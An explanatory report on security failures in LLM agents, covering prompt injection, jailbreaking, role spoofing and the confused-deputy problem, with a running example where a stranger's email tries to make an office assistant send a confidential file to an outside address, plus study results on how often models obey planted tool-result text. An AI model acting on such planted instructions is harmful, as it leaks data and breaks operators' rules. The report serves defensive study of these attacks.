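# Unauthorized tool execution, data exfiltration and policy bypass in LLM agents

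## How does text an agent reads become an action it takes?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. By itself it produces only text. An LLM agent is a larger program that contains such a model. The model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out, and the results go back to the model, which chooses again. Agents answer email, write and run code, browse the web and place orders.

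An agent usually acts with the permissions of the person or organization it serves, but it also reads text from many other people, and anyone who controls some of that text may be able to steer its actions. Three security failures can result. In unauthorized tool execution, the agent uses a tool in a way that no authorized person requested. In data exfiltration, information passes through the agent to someone with no right to it. In policy bypass, the agent breaks one of its operator's rules because the surrounding text changed how or whether the model applied it. An older term from computer security, the confused deputy, describes a program that a less privileged party leads into misusing its legitimate authority. How well the term fits LLM agents depends largely on how the agent loop works.

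### An office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with four tools. The mail reader can open any message in the user's mailbox. The file search covers every document the user may open, including contracts and salary sheets. The calendar tool can add entries to the user's calendar. The mail sender can send messages, with attachments, from the user's address to any other address.

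The company is the operator. It wrote the system prompt, a fixed text at the start of every conversation, which includes a sentence that forbids sending files outside the company. That sentence is the only protection, because the mail server would accept an outside address. The company and the user are the assistant's two principals, meaning the people or organizations on whose authority it acts.

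The user asks the assistant to summarize three unread emails, two from colleagues and one from a stranger. The stranger's email contains, among ordinary business talk, a request for the assistant to find a certain file and send it to an outside address. Neither the company nor the user wants this, but the assistant has all the permissions it would need to do it.

### One turn of the loop

Before each step, the software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the system prompt, tool descriptions, the user's request, earlier results and saved notes. The model then produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

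Some of the tokens a model produces form a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The application extracts the name and arguments from the model's response, runs the operation, and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the result. In Anthropic's interface, the application puts the result in a message with the user role, inside a block that marks it as a tool result. The cycle repeats as long as the model's response ends in a tool call.

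On the office assistant's first pass, the model outputs a call to the mail reader. The software runs it and returns three emails as text. On the second pass, the model receives the system prompt, the user's request, its own earlier call and the three emails, and predicts what comes next. The output should be a summary, but it could be a call to the file search. The software would run that call too, because nothing in a tool call records which sentence of the context caused it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that the information a security check would need has to be inferred from what happened inside a neural network, since there is no explicit record of it.

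When the company's own code runs the tools, that code can check each request and refuse it before execution. But some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the model provider's servers. The provider then runs the loop, and the application normally sees a call only after it has completed.

Siu and colleagues put the loop into a compact notation:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

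Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, either a tool call or a message to the user, and $f$ is the model. The user's prompt is $p$. The trajectory $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the list of earlier actions, each with the observation that followed it: $(a_1, \mathrm{obs}_1)$ up to $(a_{t-1}, \mathrm{obs}_{t-1})$. Memory, $M_t$, holds whatever persists between tasks, and in this scheme it includes the system prompt. A second equation covers the world outside the model, with $E$ for the state of mailboxes, files and everything else the tools touch:

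$$(E_t, \mathrm{obs}_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

An action changes the world and returns an observation, and the pair joins the trajectory.

The symbol $\sim$ means that the software samples the action from a probability distribution. The same context can therefore lead to a harmless summary on one run and a forbidden email on another, so a single clean test is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The stranger's words enter as part of $\mathrm{obs}_1$ and can affect $a_2$, $a_3$ and every later action in the task. If the agent saves a note that draws on them, they can also affect later tasks through $M_t$.

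| Part of the assistant's context | Who wrote it | Symbol | Role label |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with the rule on files | The company | $M_t$ | system |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The model, drawing on whatever it had then read | $M_t$ | varies by product |
| Request for a summary | The user | $p$ | user |
| Call to the mail reader | The model | $a_1$ | assistant |
| Two of the emails | Colleagues | $\mathrm{obs}_1$ | tool result |
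| One of the emails | The stranger | $\mathrm{obs}_1$ | tool result |

Text in the agent's context is untrusted input if someone other than the operator or user could have written it. This includes the colleagues' emails, however well the user knows the senders, and potentially the saved notes.

### One stream, with labels

The model behind an agent receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, although the screen shows separate messages. Software joins the messages into this sequence using a chat template, a set of formatting rules that puts a marker at each message boundary, followed by a role such as "system", "user" or "tool".

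*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these markers are in principle reliable, because they are special tokens that only the template can insert. If a user or a web page supplies the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens, and the difference remains visible to the model. A model can identify a passage's role by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the role beside it, an operation simple enough for a two-layer network.

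Developers then train models to give the roles different weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which each instruction has an authority level and the model is instructed to prioritize accordingly. The usual ranking, or instruction hierarchy, puts the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tool label should mark text as outside content that the model should take into account but never obey.

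The role marker attached to a piece of text is only one more input to the model's prediction. An operating system can deny a program access to a file whatever the file contains, but nothing comparable forces a model to use the marker, and training does little to make it rely on the marker alone. In ordinary conversations, user messages read like something a person wrote and tool results look like data, so a model that guesses the role from style scores about as well as one that reads the marker. Style and marker conflict only when someone deliberately writes text in the style of another role.

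Edelman and colleagues built a small set of office-like tasks in which a tool result contained text resembling a user's message in both format and content. Every model but one, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, carried out the task in that text in more than 95% of trials; the exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 72.5%. On AgentDojo, a public set of attack tasks, the models followed planted requests between 63% and 104% as often as they followed the same requests from the real user. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the requests when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came through a tool. These tests let the attacker put any characters in a tool result, which many products would not allow. The planted tasks in the office-like set were also as harmless as the real ones, so the tests measure whether agents mistake tool text for a user's message more than whether they cause harm.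 That mistake is the right thing to measure when asking whether a role label is a boundary, and the results are fairly strong evidence that it is not.

Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being its reasoning when labeled correctly, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when labeled as the user's. Confusion between roles also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

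Ye and colleagues conclude that style dominates, but later experiments by Edelman and colleagues suggest that every model uses some mixture of style and formatting, and that the mixture differs from model to model. Training also has some effect. In one of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, plain planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on all models except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models recognizing familiar attacks, which would explain why it weakens against less familiar ones.

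The system prompt's place at the top of the hierarchy is no more secure. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted one another, such as rival ways of naming a field, and varied only the order, the role and the wording of the label. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed a later line over an operator's line at the start, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's line if they acted at all. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the same policy text less often when it was in the system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared with step-by-step reasoning on or off. When a reply followed one of two conflicting instructions, it mentioned the conflict or hedged at most 3% of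 the time, so a user would seldom learn of the conflict. The office assistant's rule against sending files out is in the system prompt, where the study found instructions unreliable, though the largest commercial models may well do better than the models tested, which had up to 122 billion parameters.

Even if a model read every marker correctly, the markers would only identify the three emails as coming from the mail reader. They would not show that two came from colleagues and one from a stranger, because all mail arrives through the same channel. The model also could not ignore all instructions in tool results, since users often want them followed. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website. The site's author is as much an outsider as any attacker, but the user's task requires following the author's instructions, such as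 "bake at 350°F". Someone or something has to judge whether an outside instruction serves the user's request, and in the basic loop the model makes that judgment.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, instead followed a command inside it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection". He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input as code. Within days, people were using prompt injection on a recruitment company's Twitter bot.

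Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one slot for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current designs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the reason is that there are no instructions or data inside an LLM, "only ever 'next token'". This is slightly too strong as a description of the input, which does contain role markers the model can read, but it is right about the processing. All tokens go through the same prediction, whatever their role, and any of them can influence the result.

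In those first examples, the attacker was the person typing the input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants text where an application will later retrieve it. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a retrieved page becomes comparable to running a stranger's program. The cases they foresaw included personal assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and send mail in response to instructions in what they read.

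Prompt injection is text in the context that the model follows against the intent of the operator or user. An instruction in an email that has no effect is at most an attempted injection. The injection is direct when the user supplies the text and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction based on who the attacker is. The attacker is the system's main user in a direct injection and a third party who controls a resource the system consults in an indirect one. The main user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

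Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though many writers use the terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. In Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to subvert the model's own safety filters, while prompt injection targets an application and is possible only if that application joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text. Siu and colleagues separate jailbreaking from direct injection by the kind of request. A customer who talks a service agent into explaining the company's secret pricing formula has performed a direct injection, because only the operator's instructions forbid the answer, and the agent might properly give it to an internal auditor. Jailbreaking seeks help that is out of bounds whoever asks, such as help with a biological weapon. A model can therefore be very good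 at refusing dangerous requests and still be easy to inject.

The office assistant could face all of these attacks. If the user tells it to disregard the company's rule and email a contract to a friend, and it complies, that is direct prompt injection. If the user coaxes it into writing something the model's developer trained it always to refuse, that is a jailbreak, which doesn't depend on access to the mailbox. If it acts on the stranger's email, that is indirect prompt injection, and the file goes out from the user's address while the user waits for a summary. The request need not look dangerous. People routinely email files to one another, so little in it would trigger a filter for harmful content.

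## What is a confused deputy, and how did ordinary software deal with it?

Long before language models, many programs held one party's permissions while taking instructions from another. Norm Hardy named the resulting security problem in his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. In it, he tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does.

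### The compiler and the billing file

A compiler translates a programmer's source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also made the compiler record statistics about which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. The compiler needed permission to write there, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

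SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The license covered BILL as well as STAT, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

Hardy considers several checks for the compiler and rejects them all. It could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the code was written, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Each check relies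 on a file's name to decide whether the person who typed it may write to the file, but the name doesn't contain that information.

The debugging code was right when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license, so there was no faulty line to correct. To notice the problem at the time, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's rules also caused problems. Each new clause that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

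Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It received the customer's permissions when the customer ran it, and the license added Tymshare's. It should have used the license for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but its programmers had no way to specify this because a request to open a file named the file without indicating whose authority should apply. The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others with authority they had given it, and it was confused because it could not keep the two authorities separate.

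### Switching hats

To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) that let a program "switch hats", or select which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler selected the customer's authority before opening the debugging file, a request for BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files, and Hardy found no obvious way to extend the call to them. The changes spread through the system.

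One might object that Hardy gave up on this approach too early. Markowitz (2003), in *User and Process Identity in Access Control*, a term paper at the University of Auckland, notes that Unix has a standard mechanism for such cases, called setuid. The compiler would run as the user whenever it wrote to a file the user had named, so only the user's permissions would apply. Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, in *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (2008), describe a Mahjongg game that works this way. Players must not be able to edit the high-score file, so the game briefly runs as the file's owner to record the score, then switches back to running as the player.

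The objection is correct for Tymshare's two-party case, and Hardy concedes this when he describes the new call. But the compiler does need both its own authority and the customer's, and has to switch to the right one for each write. Hardy reminds anyone who wants to manage without capabilities (the solution his article goes on to propose) that STAT needs protection too, which rules out two simpler measures. If the compiler always ran with the customer's identity, it could write to STAT only if every customer could, and then any customer could corrupt the statistics directly. If Tymshare instead limited the license to STAT, BILL would be safe, but a customer could still name STAT as the debugging file.

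Programmers often get identity switching wrong. More than thirty years after Dennis Ritchie introduced setuid, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new flaw of this kind to illustrate their article, and found one in the first program they examined, the widely used mail server Exim. Exim relied on a system call to give up special privileges permanently, but on Linux, Solaris and AIX the call can change only one of the three user identities that the system stores for each program. An attacker who took over Exim could therefore get the privileges back.

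Unix also has a system call that lets a program keep its privileged identity and check, before opening a file, whether the invoker could have opened it, but the call is unsafe. Dean and Hu, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004), explain that an attacker can exploit the gap between the check and the opening of the file. They proved that no portable, deterministic solution exists unless the system calls themselves change, and proposed a probabilistic one. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a paper with the same main title, broke that defense and a stronger randomized version of it, and concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use the call.

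Switching also becomes harder when more parties are involved. Markowitz mentions a claim that setuid fails with more than two parties, but complains that it came with no example. One reason, according to *ACLs Don't* (2009), is that when one program passes a request to another, the information needed for a correct decision does not travel with it. Karp (2019) describes another problem in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a thread on a mailing list for capability researchers. If Bob's service logs in to Carol's service as Alice, Bob has far more of Alice's authority than the task requires. Bob may also need something that Alice has no permission to use, as the compiler needed STAT.

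### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's preferred solution replaces file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each customer would supply one for the debugging file. The compiler would write statistics with its own capability and debugging output with the customer's, so its choice of file would also specify whose authority it was using. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, and could not make the compiler write there just by knowing the file's name.

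Ordinary Unix has something close to this. When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file and what the program may do with it. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, apply the idea to Hardy's compiler. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which can then write to the file without opening anything by name.

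Most commercial systems instead use access-control lists, which record, for each resource, who may do what with it. Lists and capabilities can look like two ways of storing the same facts. Here are the facts about the Tymshare case as a table of the kind that Butler Lampson introduced, known as an access matrix:

| | Customer's debugging file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
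| Compiler, run by the customer | write | write | write |

An access-control list corresponds to a column of the access matrix, stored with the file, and a program's set of capabilities corresponds to a row, stored with the program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two are not equivalent. If permissions are stored with the files, a program needs a separate way to refer to a file, usually a name, and anyone who learns the name can use it in a request. In a capability system, the reference and the permission can be the same thing. Access lists also tend to cover whole user accounts, because keeping them up to date for every running program would be impractical. Capability systems can give each run of a program its own set of permissions.

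Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, whereas an ordinary door requires the visitor to choose a key. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it supplies a name but no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails. Tymshare's license worked the same way.

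Removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable, but not impossible. A program with a separate key for each purpose can still be confused if it tries every key until one fits. Miller and colleagues therefore put more weight on another property, "no designation without authority", which means that whoever can refer to a resource also has permission to use it. Under this rule, nobody can ask a deputy to use a resource that they have no right to use themselves.

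Some critics complained that nobody could take a capability back after giving it away. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can hand out a capability for a forwarder, a small object that passes requests on to the resource, and later switch the forwarder off. Hardy's group had worried that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but its capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms.

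A more serious limit appears in Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They wrote what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. Let $r$ be a memory location that the attacker wants to change. Let $H_c(r)$ be its final value when the attacker runs code $c$ alongside the deputy, and $A_c(r)$ its final value when the attacker runs $c$ without the deputy. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every such $r$ and every $c$,

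$$\big(\forall c':\ H_{c'}(r) = H_c(r)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\big(\exists c'':\ A_{c''}(r) = H_c(r)\big).$$

In words, the attacker gains nothing from the deputy, because the attacker either has no influence on what ends up in the location or could have put the same value there directly.

By this definition, capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, but not those in which the deputy already has the right destination and the attacker influences the content. Rajani and colleagues suggest SQL injection through a web server as an example, because the server is allowed to use the database but the visitor influences what it does there. They prove that capabilities are enough to prevent confused deputy attacks if the deputy's code and the initial memory contain no reference to a location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to. They call this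 restriction "extremely strong", and a compiler that keeps a statistics file would violate it.

Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it and blocks writes of low-trust values to high-trust locations. A version with less overhead follows only values that the program copies. The full version also follows influence through the program's branches, and it prevents every attack that fits the definition without restricting how people write programs. But some influence is legitimate. In Rajani and colleagues' telling of the Tymshare story, the compiler writes the bills itself, and a customer's source file properly affects the amount due. The programmer therefore has to mark that part of the program as an intended exception.

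### Browsers, cloud accounts and chips

In cross-site request forgery, the deputy is a web browser. When someone logs in to a bank, the browser stores a cookie that identifies the session and normally attaches it to later requests to that bank. Mozilla's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* explains how a malicious site can exploit this by making a visitor's browser send the bank a transfer request. The bank accepts the request because the cookie is genuine, although the attacker has never seen it. The cookie is ambient authority because the browser may attach it no matter which site prompted the request.

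The classic fix is a token, an unpredictable value that the bank places in its own forms and requires back with each request. The attacker can't guess the value, so can't compose a valid request. A newer fix uses a header that browsers now send to indicate whether a request came from the same site or a different one. The server can then reject requests from other sites. The essay *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, written as background for a protection feature in the programming language Go, describes this as the recommended method. All major browsers have supported it since 2023, and developers don't have to add anything to individual forms. Sites can also restrict when browsers send a cookie, but Mozilla treats this only as an extra layer of defense. Attempts to make the restriction a default mostly failed because they broke single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many sites.

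Clickjacking exploits the same authority through the visitor's own click. A malicious site loads a page from another site invisibly over something harmless, such as a game, so the visitor's click lands on a real button. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* identifies the browser as the deputy here too, because it loads the hidden page with the user's cookies on the malicious site's instructions. A token in the form doesn't prevent this, because the hidden page is genuine and includes the token. Waterken proposed putting an unguessable secret in the address of any page with sensitive buttons, so that an attacker could not load the page at all. The standard fix is narrower. The server sends a header telling the browser not to display the page inside another site's page. This blocks the invisible overlay but not a variant Waterken described, which relies on timing instead.

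In cloud computing, the confused deputy can be a company. *The confused deputy problem*, part of the documentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example in which a customer hires a firm called Example Corp to monitor its spending and lets the firm use a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's account. The role's identifier is not secret, so another of Example Corp's customers can submit it as their own. Example Corp will then use its legitimate permission to open the first customer's account on behalf of the second.

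To prevent this, Example Corp assigns every customer a unique "external ID" and includes it in each request it makes for that customer. The account's owner sets the role to accept only requests with the owner's ID. When the other customer submits the stolen identifier, Example Corp's request contains that customer's ID rather than the owner's, so AWS refuses it. Example Corp must control the IDs because a dishonest customer who could choose one would copy the victim's.

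Amazon's own services can be confused deputies too. If a storage area accepts records from AWS's logging service without conditions, anyone who knows the area's name can direct the service to write there. The owner can prevent this with a rule that accepts records only when the service is acting for a specified account.

MITRE, which maintains a public catalog of software and hardware weaknesses, lists the general problem as "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary" (*CWE-441*). Under this entry, a product has the weakness if it forwards a request without adequately preserving the request's original source. Forwarding is often legitimate, so the entry also requires that the product have different access from the requester, that the attacker be unable to reach the target directly, and that the attacker be able to create a request that the product was not meant to forward.

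In MITRE's main example, untrusted code on a chip's microcontroller cannot read registers that hold design secrets, but it can instruct the memory-transfer controller to copy them somewhere readable. The transfer controller makes the request under its own identity, so the chip allows it. MITRE recommends passing the identity of whoever started the transaction through to the target. The external ID and the browser's origin header follow the same principle. Only the token and the secret address resemble Hardy's capabilities.

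The term's boundaries remain unsettled. MITRE notes that the confused deputy could be called a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker, because the vulnerable program nearly always has the authority that the attacker exploits. That reading would cover almost any attack on an LLM agent and explain little about it. Karp suggested a more specific test. Suppose Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, there is a confused deputy vulnerability. Mark Miller replied that this was a great heuristic for finding confused deputies, but not a definition.

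## How are the three failures defined and told apart?

This report defines the three failures by what the agent violated. Unauthorized tool execution violates somebody's right to decide what the agent does, data exfiltration violates a limit on who may have certain information, and policy bypass violates a rule about the agent's own behavior. How a failure began can't tell them apart, because the same hostile email could make an agent add a calendar entry, leak a contract or ignore its operator's rules.

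### Three definitions

Unauthorized tool execution occurs when an agent makes a tool call, or supplies an argument to one, that no principal with the authority to order it has ordered. An order includes the calls needed to carry it out, even if they aren't mentioned. A user who asks for a summary of three emails has also ordered the call to the mail reader, because the assistant can't write the summary without it. The definition covers arguments because an outsider may influence only part of a call. If a user asks for a payment and a web page determines which account receives the money, the user ordered the payment but not the account.

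Data exfiltration is the movement of information through the agent to a recipient who doesn't have permission to have it. The agent usually has permission to read the information. Exfiltration can happen without a tool call, because an ordinary reply can leak information if the wrong person reads it. In security, "exfiltration" usually suggests theft, but here it includes accidental leaks.

Policy bypass is behavior that breaks a rule the operator or user gave the agent, because the context changed how or whether the model applied the rule. Unlike the other two definitions, this one includes a cause, because otherwise every random slip that broke a rule would count. It covers only rules that the model has to apply. If the company's mail server rejected outside addresses, that rule would not be covered, because nothing written in an email could change how the server applied it.

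A rule for the agent is different from a limit on the user's authority. A company might let its staff email brochures to anyone but forbid its assistant to send any file outside the company. The assistant should then refuse to email a brochure to a customer, even if the employee who asks is allowed to send it.

### Three versions of the office assistant's mistake

Suppose the user has again asked the office assistant to summarize three unread emails, one of them from a stranger. The stranger's email proposes a meeting, and the assistant adds it to the user's calendar. This is only unauthorized tool execution, because the user asked for a summary and nothing more. It isn't data exfiltration, since the calendar is the user's own and nobody learns anything new, and it isn't policy bypass, since the company has no rule about calendars. The call is unauthorized even though the user might be glad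 of the entry. If the user had told the assistant to add any meeting people propose, the same call would have been authorized.

Suppose the assistant does what the stranger in the original example wanted and finds a confidential file, then emails it to an outside address. Both tool calls are unauthorized because nobody entitled to order the search or the email did so. The incident is also data exfiltration because the stranger has no permission to have the file. The system prompt forbids sending files outside the company, so if the stranger's wording led the model to overlook that rule or make an exception, the incident is a policy bypass as well.

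Changing one fact in the example can remove one failure and leave the other two. If the file were a public brochure, sending it to the stranger would not be exfiltration, but the calls would still be unauthorized and the rule would still be broken. If the company had never written the rule, there would be no policy bypass, but the calls would still be unauthorized and the file would still leak. Data can also leak without an unauthorized call. For example, a user might request a summary in a shared chat, and the assistant might include salary figures from a colleague's email, which other people in the chat then read.

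It may be hard to establish whether the broken rule in the file case counts as a policy bypass. If the model would have sent the file however anyone phrased the request, the rule was ineffective regardless of the email. The tool call looks the same either way, so a single log isn't enough to tell. An investigator could run the task many times with and without the suspect wording and compare how often the model breaks the rule.

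A policy bypass can occur without the other two failures. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a public brochure to a printing firm. The user is authorized to request this and the firm is allowed to have the brochure, but the company's rule against sending files out has no exception for brochures. An email in the context mentions an exception that the company never made. The model concludes that the rule doesn't apply and sends the file.

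### How the public lists divide the field

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its ranked lists of web security risks, released its first list for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) highlighted agent behavior hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse among the ten entries. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* calls the hijacking entry "Agent Goal Hijack" and illustrates it with EchoLeak, a case in which hidden prompts made a workplace assistant leak data. The entry is named for the hijacking, although EchoLeak is known for the data leak that followed.

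Other summaries of the list show the same mixture. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists data exfiltration as a possible result of both goal hijack and tool misuse. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can come from ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, so that entry combines attacks with accidents. Identity and privilege abuse covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials. This entry spans two of the failures, because leaking a credential is data exfiltration and using one for a task nobody ordered is unauthorized tool execution.

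OWASP (2026) updated its separate list for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media reports that prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Prompt injection is a cause, disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a condition in which a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, which can last for years before anything goes wrong. Invicti, a security company, notes that the prompt injection entry now also covers memory persistence and "agentic blast radius", meaning how much damage an injected agent can do. The entry therefore includes some consequences of prompt injection as well as the cause.

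Hidden context exposure, which the 2025 edition called system prompt leakage, is further down the list. It covers anything the model receives but the user isn't meant to see, such as developer instructions and tool descriptions. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material and not to rely on it as the only control for authorization or policy. The office assistant's company relies on it in this way.

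The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates causes from outcomes more carefully. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and, separately, by what the attacker can control. An attacker who controls a document or web page that the system will read has "resource control", which makes indirect prompt injection possible. The taxonomy lists that technique under three goals, with the same identifying number each time, because it can disrupt a service, corrupt its behavior or expose private data. These goals are broader than the three failures defined here. Corrupted behavior, which the taxonomy calls an integrity violation, includes a false summary as well as a hijacked agent. Disruption, which it calls an availability breakdown, includes injected text that makes a model work through a slow task before answering. Such an attack falls outside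 all three failures unless it involves tool calls that nobody ordered.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems that is still updated, also has two levels. Tactics are an adversary's goals, such as exfiltration or privilege escalation, and techniques are the means. A jailbreak, for example, can help an adversary evade a model's safeguards to extract information, or gain privileges by invoking tools. Some entries name both a goal and a means. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an agent's tool sending sensitive data to an attacker inside its input parameters, as part of an apparently legitimate action, so the same event is both a tool call and a leak. *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the call alone, including cases where the agent has tools that the user could not reach directly.

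The table shows how the entries correspond to the three failures. An entry marked "All three" can lead to any of them, but a single incident may involve only one.

| List | Entry | What the entry describes | Corresponding failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, agents | Goal hijack | Cause | All three |
| OWASP, agents | Tool misuse | Outcome with several causes | Unauthorized tool execution, often with exfiltration |
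| OWASP, agents | Identity and privilege abuse | Condition and outcome | Unauthorized tool execution; exfiltration if credentials leak |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt injection | Cause | All three |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Sensitive information disclosure | Outcome | Data exfiltration |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Excessive agency | Condition | Mainly unauthorized tool execution |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Hidden context exposure | Outcome | Data exfiltration; can prepare a policy bypass |
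| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Cause | All three |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation | Attacker's goal | Includes unauthorized tool execution |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Privacy compromise | Attacker's goal | Data exfiltration |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Misuse enablement | Attacker's goal | Policy bypass, mostly by users |
| MITRE | Prompt injection | Cause | All three |
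| MITRE | Context poisoning | Cause | All three |
| MITRE | Jailbreak | Cause | Policy bypass, sometimes followed by the others |
| MITRE | Agent tool invocation | Attacker's action | Unauthorized tool execution |
| MITRE | Exfiltration via tool invocation | Action and outcome | Unauthorized tool execution and exfiltration |

A checklist can reasonably mix causes, conditions and outcomes, since a developer has to think about all of them, but the mixture causes problems when people count incidents by entry. Filing EchoLeak only under goal hijack undercounts leaks, and filing it under both headings counts it twice in the total. No entry corresponds to policy bypass alone. Misuse enablement comes closest, because it means deliberately circumventing restrictions that a system's owner imposed, including those in a system prompt. But it concerns people who want forbidden output for themselves,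 and the user in the brochure case wanted nothing improper.

### Four properties of a secure action

Siu and colleagues propose a more exact scheme. They argue that whether any action is secure depends on its execution context $C_t$, which comprises the user's prompt, the earlier steps, the agent's memory, the state of the outside world, the list of authenticated sources and a record of who may access what. For example, the same call to delete a file may be a cleanup that the user requested or sabotage prompted by instructions on a web page.

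An action is secure in this scheme if it has four properties. Checking them requires five functions, which Siu and colleagues call oracles. An oracle specifies what a checker would need to know, but it may not be computable.

Task alignment means the agent is pursuing a permissible objective. The function $H_p$ extracts the objective $o_0$ from the user's prompt, here "summarize three unread emails". This objective must belong to $O$, the set of objectives the agent may pursue. The function $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the steps so far serve $o_0$ and 0 otherwise.

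Action alignment applies the same test to the next action alone, using the function $H_a$. An agent can be on task overall and still fail this test. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a cooking assistant asked to suggest recipes turns on the microphone to record the household's conversation. The recording might reveal useful ingredients, but a request for recipes doesn't authorize it.

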